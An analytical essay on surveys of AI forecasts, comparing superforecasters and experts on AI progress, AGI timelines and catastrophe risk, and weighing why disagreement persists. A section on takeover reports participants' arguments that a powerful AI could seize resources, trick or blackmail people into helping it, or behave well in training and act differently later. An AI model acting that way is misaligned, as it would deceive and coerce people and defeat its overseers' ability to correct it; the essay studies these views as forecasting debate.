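In the first three waves, all in 2025, the two groups were already fairly close. On forecasts where one answer clearly meant more AI progress, superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69% of cases, expected less progress in 26%, and expected more in 4%. For example, the median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median expert said 20%. Because there were only 60 superforecasters, some real differences may have been too small to detect.

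Experts disagreed widely with one another. When they were asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the most confident quarter gave at least an 81% chance and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. The odds at those two cutoffs differ by a factor of ten. Profession explained little of this disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, compared as groups, gave similar forecasts.

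### Superforecasters moved further

The best evidence of change comes from a question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists twice, in summer 2025 and in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026). Panelists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers. The averages below cover only people who answered both times.

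| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters moved in the same direction, but superforecasters moved about twice as far. The gap between them shrank by just over half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", which was the experts' view in both years.

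This is a bigger relative change than either debate produced, although the scale measures how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it will be. It is also a change in averages, and about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

Superforecasters probably moved further because their earlier forecasts had been less accurate. In October 2026, Todd, who is on the panel, compared forecasts with results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by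 the end of 2026, well above every group's average, but the best AI system had reached 53% a year earlier.

### When the panel expects AGI

Wave 8 also covered AGI, with a demanding definition. The system must be on the market and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the human labor.

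The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Their implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The superforecasters' implied chance reaches 40% in 2047.

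In the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, and AI experts gave it 46%. The superforecasters' figure has since roughly doubled, while the experts' figure is slightly lower. The experts may not have become more cautious, because different people produced the two sets of numbers and the tournament left it to Bostrom to judge whether AGI exists. The institute reported no 2025 answers to the same AGI question, so readers can't tell from these results how far either group's dates moved in the past year.

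Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some narrower milestones. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate drops below 80%. The median superforecaster expects that length to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with human forecasters. In Wave 5, published in February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030.

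Someone can expect AI to pass a test soon and still doubt that passing it will change much. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected when the institute's blog called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) cites the institute's full report, where many superforecasters explained that the benchmark favors AI. It includes a lot of questions about weather, sport and financial data, and with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but its objection is fair.

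### Wave 9: harm and catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's risks directly in Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for disasters of two very different sizes.

The smaller one is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the 2050 and 2035 figures puts the chance of such an event by 2035 at about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

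Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, the reverse of 2022. But this is little help in settling the older dispute, because the threshold is so low. A single transport accident could meet it, whereas a catastrophe as the tournament defined it would have to kill about 16 million times as many people as this threshold requires. The causes that panelists named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate misuse. Even people who think AI will never try to take control can expect all of these.

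Superforecasters were also the group most likely to think AI would be good for the US overall. In Wave 8, 69.8% of them expected a positive effect over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

The larger disaster, in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, is close to the tournament's catastrophe. Panelists forecast it under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' median forecasts with the tournament's, which did not assume any scenario.

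| AI catastrophe by | Experts 2026, slow | Experts 2026, rapid | AI experts 2022 | Superforecasters 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% | 2.13% |

The panel's median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10% even if AI surpasses the best humans by 2030. That is slightly below the forecast from the tournament's AI experts, who were not asked to assume such rapid progress. If progress is slow, the median expert nearly agrees with the superforecasters of 2022. The most likely explanation for the panel's lower forecasts is its membership. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, while the new panel draws much more on economists and policy specialists.

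Optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives society less time to adapt. The collaboration's participants had been more split over whether explosive economic growth would be a bad sign. The panelists disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow to this size. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections first. On that view, a 70% chance of a harm event is partly a reason to expect no catastrophe.

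Experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Given rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Given slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

The other questions in Wave 9 concerned governments and crime:

- Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
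- If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.
- The median expert expects the FBI to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

The first of these almost came true within days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, but the order didn't count because the company had already released them.

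### An error about the odds of rapid progress

A single estimate of catastrophe risk would require weighting each scenario by its probability. The panel's first wave seemed to provide those probabilities. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

The institute had not asked for that probability. As the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Predicting a vote share is different from estimating the probability of an outcome, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

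Numbers adapted from titotal's example show how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is not. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, her best forecast of the vote share is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Working backwards, she would predict a 23% share only if she gave rapid progress about a 4% chance.

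If every future other than the rapid one carries the slow scenario's 2% risk, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall catastrophe risk of 3.8% by 2100, and a 4% chance gives 2.3%. The true average could be different, because panelists may have answered different questions. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the task.

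The institute corrected its white paper, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with first noticing the problem. According to titotal, Karger defended the question because the institute wants to score its panelists, and people may not agree in 2030 on whether progress was rapid, but the institute can still count votes. Karger added that the error did not greatly affect the white paper's main findings, and titotal accepts that the criticism concerns one question out of 18.

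The institute has good reason to ask about votes, because the answers can be scored, but it could also ask people what they believe, as titotal recommends. The mistake doesn't affect the Wave 9 forecasts, which are conditional on each scenario. For Wave 8's AGI question, respondents do give a probability, but of a majority vote rather than of AGI itself.

### Comparing 2026 with the eightfold gap

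Wave 9's published forecasts don't cover human extinction or a comparable outcome, so they include no figure to compare directly with the eightfold gap of 2022. For the 10% catastrophe, the institute's summary gives medians for experts but not for superforecasters. The remaining comparisons are below, with gaps measured in powers of ten of the odds.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
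| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (2022) | 3% | 0.38% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 (2022) | 12% | 2.13% | 0.8 |
| AGI by 2050 (2022) | 46% | 20.5% | 0.5 |
| AI harm event by 2050 (2026) | 62% | 70% | 0.2, reversed |
| AGI before 2100 (2026) | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The panel supports the conclusion that experts and superforecasters now largely agree about how fast AI will improve, mainly because superforecasters raised their forecasts. It does not show that a gap of 0.9 has shrunk to almost nothing, because the groups were already closer on AGI than on extinction in 2022, and the 2026 questions are all about events that both groups consider likely.

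Experts and superforecasters may still disagree about how the same AI progress would affect the world. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress than with slow progress, but by a smaller margin.

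The panel's experts also do not expect explosive economic growth. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 is 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The tournament's AI experts had given a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. That outcome is easier to reach in one way, because growth in any year would count, but the panel's median expert still seems closer to the superforecasters of 2022 on this point than to the tournament's AI experts.

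None of these results suggests that superforecasters now put the risk of extinction from AI near 5%. The collaboration's skeptics said that such a shift would move them most. Two rough calculations suggest how far below 5% superforecasters may be. If they now give AGI about a 60% chance by 2070, as the experts' dates imply, and still hold the conditional risks from the survey after the tournament, their estimate would rise from 0.225% to about 0.65%. Even if they adopted the panel experts' 10% for a catastrophe after rapid progress, and assumed, like the tournament's AI experts, that one catastrophe in four would end in extinction, their estimate would be 2.5%.

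## Why so few people changed their minds

The panelists revised their forecasts of AI progress after a year of surprises, but long debates about extinction did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues consider four possible reasons. The groups may have engaged too little with each other's arguments, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters well beyond AI. They also suggest that personality, training and social circles may shape people's views, though they did not test this.

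### When hearing the arguments makes a difference

In the collaboration, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the question and could list the other side's main arguments, but hardly changed their mind. This suggests that their skepticism didn't come simply from never having heard a good case for AI risk.

A single event can change opinions more among people who know less about the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will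 cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
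| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

People at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the experts. This suggests that the arguments have most of their effect the first time someone hears them properly.

The evidence about the most expert attendees is weak because only two of them changed their answers, and attendees rated their own expertise. The attendees had also chosen to come to an event with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the paper's two authors. They answered the second survey right after the talk, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

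Still, the result fits the collaboration well. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges of probability, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". On that scale, only four or five of the collaboration's 22 participants would have changed their answer, all of them in the concerned group. About 80% would have given the same answer twice, much like the Harvard attendees who knew the subject best. (The skeptics all started and finished below 5%, so this scale would have hidden their changes.)

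Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain more of the disagreement among AI experts in general than it did in the collaboration. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, an argument that the collaboration's skeptics could summarise. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. A debate among experts like these might change more minds than the collaboration did, because many participants would be hearing the arguments for the first time.

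### What happened when forecasters got an experimental result

Different expectations for the years up to 2030 explain little of the dispute. Even the crux that would do most to bring the two sides together is expected to remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. But the organisers asked about one crux at a time, so they don't know how people would react to several surprises together.

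In forecasts of biological risk, by contrast, an experiment could test one of the disputed points. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned some of them access to large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions of the result by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% and 6.6% did, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' median forecasts were the closest to the result, and the virologists' were the furthest off.

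The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That is about the same as the ratio between the odds of the collaboration's two groups. Three months later, 65 of the 77 saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The middle half of the forecasts now covered a much narrower range.

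This fits the view that people keep disagreeing mainly because they lack evidence that both sides accept. But the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's numbers at the same time, so either could have narrowed the range. They may also have disagreed less stubbornly than the collaboration's participants, whom the organisers had picked for their opposing views.

Superforecasters and experts have also given similar estimates of AI-related biological risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research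 Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also reports similar medians for the two groups, though from only six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed its estimates.

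The subject alone can't explain this agreement. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters', although few experts answered. The questions the groups agree on are about a far smaller disaster and a date only a few years away. AI forecasts follow the same pattern. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar chances of an AI accident or attack that kills 50 people.

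### Wider outcomes and longer periods

At one participant's suggestion, the collaboration's organisers also surveyed both groups about what AI might do over the next thousand years. They asked about six bad outcomes:

- people use AI to cause human extinction on purpose
- AI intentionally causes extinction
- AI unintentionally causes extinction
- misused or misaligned AI cuts the human population by half
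- misuse of AI lowers people's average rating of their lives below 4 out of 10
- misaligned AI or an AI accident lowers that rating below 4 out of 10

The table compares the groups' answers with their forecasts for narrower events.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in powers of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 2.32 |
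| AI kills over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 1.67 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 0.82 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.19 |

Measured in powers of ten, the gap almost disappears when the question covers more kinds of disaster and a longer period. Broadening the question from existential catastrophe to any of the six outcomes narrows the gap by 1.5 powers of ten, and extending the period to 3023 narrows it by another 0.6. Measured in percentage points, the gap grows when more disasters are included and shrinks only when the period is extended.

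Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise longer time horizons in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. According to the abstract on Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, the differences between the two groups shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond, until both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes at 30% to 40%.

The two groups may have feared different outcomes despite their similar totals. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to about 15.5%, nearly half of its 35% for any bad outcome by then. The skeptics' add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. (Adding medians gives only a rough figure.) The skeptics gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to misuse of AI making people's lives much worse. If the skeptics also had such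 outcomes in mind for later centuries, the two groups gave similar probabilities to very different futures.

The timing differs too. The concerned group put a 35% chance on a bad outcome before 2100, 3% on one between 2100 and 2200, and 1% on one in the remaining centuries. The skeptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Suppose that humanity reaches 2100 without any of the six outcomes. The risk that remains until 3023 is then roughly:

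- Concerned: (40% − 35%) ÷ 65% ≈ 8%
- Skeptics: (30% − 7.6%) ÷ 92.4% ≈ 24%

The concerned participants seem to expect one very dangerous transition, after which humanity is fairly safe if it survives. The skeptics expect the danger to build up slowly, so they would be the more worried group once humanity had survived the transition.

Different long-run expectations are therefore a large part of the explanation, but they raise the further question of why the two groups hold them.

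### When AI would take over and what it would want

The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over them as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics' median is not very robust, because there were only 11 skeptics and three of them answered "never". Some participants didn't think this change would necessarily be bad.

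The skeptics' date is surprising because they were 90% confident of very capable AI by 2100, at least 350 years earlier. When the organisers looked into this gap, the skeptics gave several reasons for it:

- Some important tasks may keep requiring people long after AI can do most of them, as happened with self-driving cars.
- AI would need physical abilities to control resources, and machines find these harder to acquire than skill at reasoning (Moravec's paradox).
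- AI may run out of useful training data.
- People may decide not to deploy powerful AI, or it may cost too much to run. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The concerned group expected a much shorter delay. Its members argued that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research, and that an AI wouldn't need robots because it could work through computers or get people to help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them.

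Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. When the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of six. The collaboration's participants also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have.

The skeptics thought an AI could have a huge variety of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected some other skeptics would find this high. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Dean argued that deceiving people would use up an AI's resources and make it perform worse, so developers would probably notice.

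The concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people without hating them. Xander expected it to want the Earth's resources, especially early on, before it could get resources elsewhere. Riley thought that an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity would have no reason to spare the rest. Stella thought that someone would eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that AI systems that are safe only because of restrictions on what they can do could not stop it.

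They also disagreed about whether training would give AI human values. One skeptic expected it to, because AI learns from human data. Stella answered that an AI could imitate people's behaviour in training without thinking like them, and then act differently in a new situation.

### Two starting points

Many of these arguments stem from a more general disagreement about how to predict unprecedented events. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The skeptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they find it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will die out within a century. The concerned group starts from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. To them, the extraordinary claim is that humanity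 would survive alongside something smarter than itself.

The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except where the theory rests on something as solid as mathematics. The concerned participants knew such arguments often fail, but thought historical frequencies were an even worse guide to something as new as advanced AI.

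Teshi, from the concerned group, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. Concerned people list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those. A made-up example shows how far apart the two methods can end up:

- Six things must go wrong, and each has a one-in-three chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk of catastrophe is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%.
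- Five things must go right, and each has a 95% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the risk is 23%.

None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, yet the results are close to the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. Both methods would give the same answer if used correctly, because the chances of survival and catastrophe must add up to 100%. But it is easy to overlook other routes to disaster when listing what must go wrong, and other ways to survive when listing what must go right. It is also easy to forget that failures can make further failures more likely, and successes further successes. Participants who disagree in this way could compare their lists step by step, which would at least show where their numbers conflict.

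Different starting points can also survive a great deal of shared evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The skeptics go from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group goes from 20% to 71%. Both are now much more worried, but the gap between their odds is still 2.32 powers of ten. The gap narrows only if one side learns something the other already knew, or if the two react differently to the same evidence.

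Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar explanation for why so few people changed their minds. The groups had different prior beliefs, and talking to each other gave them little new evidence about AI. If so, the disagreement could last even if both groups were reasonable. But this doesn't explain why their prior beliefs differed.

### Trust, temperament and self-selection

An opponent's opinion can be evidence, but only to someone who trusts the opponent's judgment. The two groups' answers about future changes of mind among superforecasters and alignment researchers showed that neither trusted the other's judgment enough to follow it very far. This distrust comes partly from the disagreement itself, since people who think an argument is bad have a reason to doubt those who find it convincing.

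Personality may matter too. The organisers noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so these are only impressions. The skeptics may also have picked up their working habits in forecasting tournaments.

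Pessimists may also be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that tournament participants who saw a higher risk from biological disasters also tended to see higher risks from AI and nuclear weapons. It accepts that superforecasters could be too optimistic, but considers it more likely that the experts are too pessimistic. People who overestimate such risks may be drawn to studying them, and may then get little feedback to correct their estimates.

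In the tournament, the experts rated the dangers from natural pathogens and asteroids about as low as the superforecasters did, which is evidence against general pessimism as the main explanation. Pessimism about new technology in particular would fit the results better, but it is hard to distinguish from justified concern.

Motivated reasoning could keep either side from changing its mind. Karger and colleagues suggested that tournament participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, but this explanation doesn't show which group is wrong. Psychologists who use such explanations may have the same failings. In *Psychological Elitism* (2025), Gregory Mitchell and Tetlock argue that anyone who attributes other people's views to hidden motives must first show that their own reasoning is free of them.

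### How to test these explanations

Some of the skeptics' assumptions can be tested fairly directly. If slow adoption keeps AI from gaining power, there should be a long delay between when AI can do a job and when it is widely used to do it. Two skeptics said in follow-up interviews that they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. The skeptics' distrust of theory is harder to test, but researchers could collect old predictions that relied on several steps of reasoning and count how many came true. Rosenberg and colleagues also propose checking whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't.

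The concerned group's comparison with other species depends partly on history. Learning more about the fate of other human species had already led one participant to lower their forecast. A fuller study could look at how often less intelligent species died out after humans arrived, and whether the cause was hunting, competition for land or something else. The findings might still not apply to AI, which doesn't need food or farmland. Experiments on whether AI systems acquire goals that their developers didn't intend would be more relevant.

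Even good experiments may not resolve the disagreement, because people who start with different assumptions can reasonably interpret the same result differently. If today's AI systems behave safely, a skeptic of AI risk can take this as evidence that people know how to control AI, but someone who expects the danger to begin only when AI surpasses humans will give it much less weight.

The collaboration is not enough to establish which of these explanations is right. It involved 22 people over two months, just after the release of GPT-4, and had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating. The *Risk Analysis* abstract says the groups did not change their long-term estimates, which is a reasonable summary but leaves out the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. The abstract recommends repeating the work with other experts, on other subjects and over other periods.

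Repeating the debate on another subject would be especially informative if some of the same people took part. If those who dismissed theoretical arguments about AI also dismissed theoretical arguments about, say, geoengineering, a general difference in outlook would become a more convincing explanation. If the groups split along different lines, their disagreement about AI would more likely come from their beliefs about AI itself.

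## Whether lasting disagreement justifies a wide credal set

Nobody has established why the collaboration's two groups stayed so far apart, but people who must act on their forecasts can't wait for an explanation. They could keep both medians, 0.12% and 20%, in a credal set. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether reasonable people can still disagree after hearing each other out.

### Agreeing to disagree

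A theorem in Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, seems to rule out lasting disagreement. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone starts with, and a posterior is the one they reach after taking in their evidence. The posteriors are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

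For example, an urn might hold either two red balls and one white, or one red and two white. Ann and Bob think these equally likely. Each secretly draws a ball and puts it back. Ann draws red and now gives a two-thirds chance that the urn is mostly red, while Bob draws white and gives one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other drew. The two draws cancel out, and both return to 50%.

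In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that someone's opinion summarises everything they know, so learning it can remove any disagreement that comes from having different information, even if neither person describes that information.

Now suppose Ann had started at 80% and Bob at 20%. After they exchange numbers and work out each other's draws, they are back at 80% and 20%. They have the same evidence, they know each other's opinions, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They will disagree for as long as the evidence stays the same.

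The collaboration at least roughly met the common knowledge condition, since participants learned about one another's estimates and a few revised their own as a result. It most clearly failed the common prior condition, because the two groups started from different assumptions about how to predict unprecedented events.

Aumann's proof also needs some less obvious assumptions. It must be common knowledge that the two people share a prior and that both revise it by the standard rule. They must also learn only true things, and always know what they know. Relaxing any of these assumptions can allow people with the same prior to disagree. The collaboration's participants doubted one another's reasoning, so they could not treat an opponent's number as a reliable summary of evidence the way Ann treats Bob's.

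The groups' failure to converge therefore doesn't prove that either was irrational, though either may still have been, because someone with an absurd prior can follow Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Advice for an outsider

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between "epistemic peers", people with the same evidence, expertise and reasoning ability. The skeptics and the concerned group may not have regarded each other as peers, but an outsider who can't tell which group is more reliable might treat them as peers.

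Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight, which usually means splitting the difference. An outsider who split the difference between 0.12% and 20% would arrive at about 10%. But "equal weight" is ambiguous, and Jehle and Fitelson (2009) consider several rules that could count as giving it.

Other supporters of equal weight think that disagreement between peers is a reason to suspend judgment, which typically means 50% for someone who must give a single probability. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, reject this with an example. If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and another gives it 90%, it would be foolish for both to switch to 50%, since they agree that rain is much more likely than not. The result would be even odder with the AI forecasts, because an outsider who moved to 50%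 after seeing forecasts of 0.12% and 20% would be more worried than either side.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects to giving both sides of a disagreement equal weight because doing so ignores how well each side has judged the evidence. Two people with terrible reasons for their opinions could then arrive at a respectable view just by meeting in the middle. Kelly argues that the right response depends on all the evidence, including the original arguments and the disagreement itself, so a person who has judged the arguments correctly may be entitled to stay close to their original view.

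This advice is harder for an outsider to follow, because they have no original view to stay close to. They would have to judge the arguments themselves, which the typical skeptic had already spent 80 hours doing. If they chose a side, they would also face a difficulty that Catherine Elgin describes in Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*. It is hard to feel sure of a belief while accepting that an equally competent person reasonably considers it irrational. Someone who easily dismisses a peer's view also loses a good way to find their own mistakes.

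The number of people on each side can matter too. If nine out of ten peers agree, Elkin and Wheeler think the tenth may have to accept being wrong. The collaboration's split of 11 against 11 can't be used this way, because the institute chose those numbers.

These positions reflect a dispute about whether the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. *Impermissive Bayesianism* uses the term "evidential uniqueness" for the condition that a person's evidence alone determines what they should believe. If that condition holds, and the two groups had essentially the same evidence by the end, at least one of them misjudged it. Permissivists deny the condition, so on their view both groups might be rational.

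Permissivism doesn't imply that one should adopt a credal set, so the case for a set needs a separate argument. If 0.12% and 20% are both rational, an outsider could pick either and be rational too. Nor does favoring a set imply permissivism, since Elkin and Wheeler think that there is exactly one correct response to a disagreement between peers, and that this response is a set.

### Why keep both numbers

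The philosopher Isaac Levi, who used the term "credal set", thought that people who disagree should set aside the claims they dispute and investigate from the beliefs they share, without assuming that either side is right. For the collaboration, this would mean suspending judgment between 0.12% and 20% while keeping everything the groups agree on, such as the roughly 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100.

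Levi thought that someone who examines the evidence carefully can conclude that any single probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", so he did not see holding a set of probabilities as a failure to make up one's mind.

Elkin and Wheeler also argue that averaging two people's probabilities can lose something they agree on. In their example, one meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain and a 20% chance that a biased coin will land heads, while another gives 55% and 60%. Both agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Averaging their probabilities for each combination of coin and weather gives a 20.5% chance of heads and rain together. But the average chances of rain and heads are 47.5% and 40%, so if the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 19%. Under the averaged probabilities, learning that the coin landed heads would therefore raise the chance of rain, which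 both meteorologists reject.

The same thing happens with one of the collaboration's cruxes. The median member of each group thought 4% annual US economic growth would give them no information about the risk of catastrophe. The table treats each group's medians as one person's opinion and averages the two.

| | Chance of 4% growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
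| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Skeptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Average | 17.5% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

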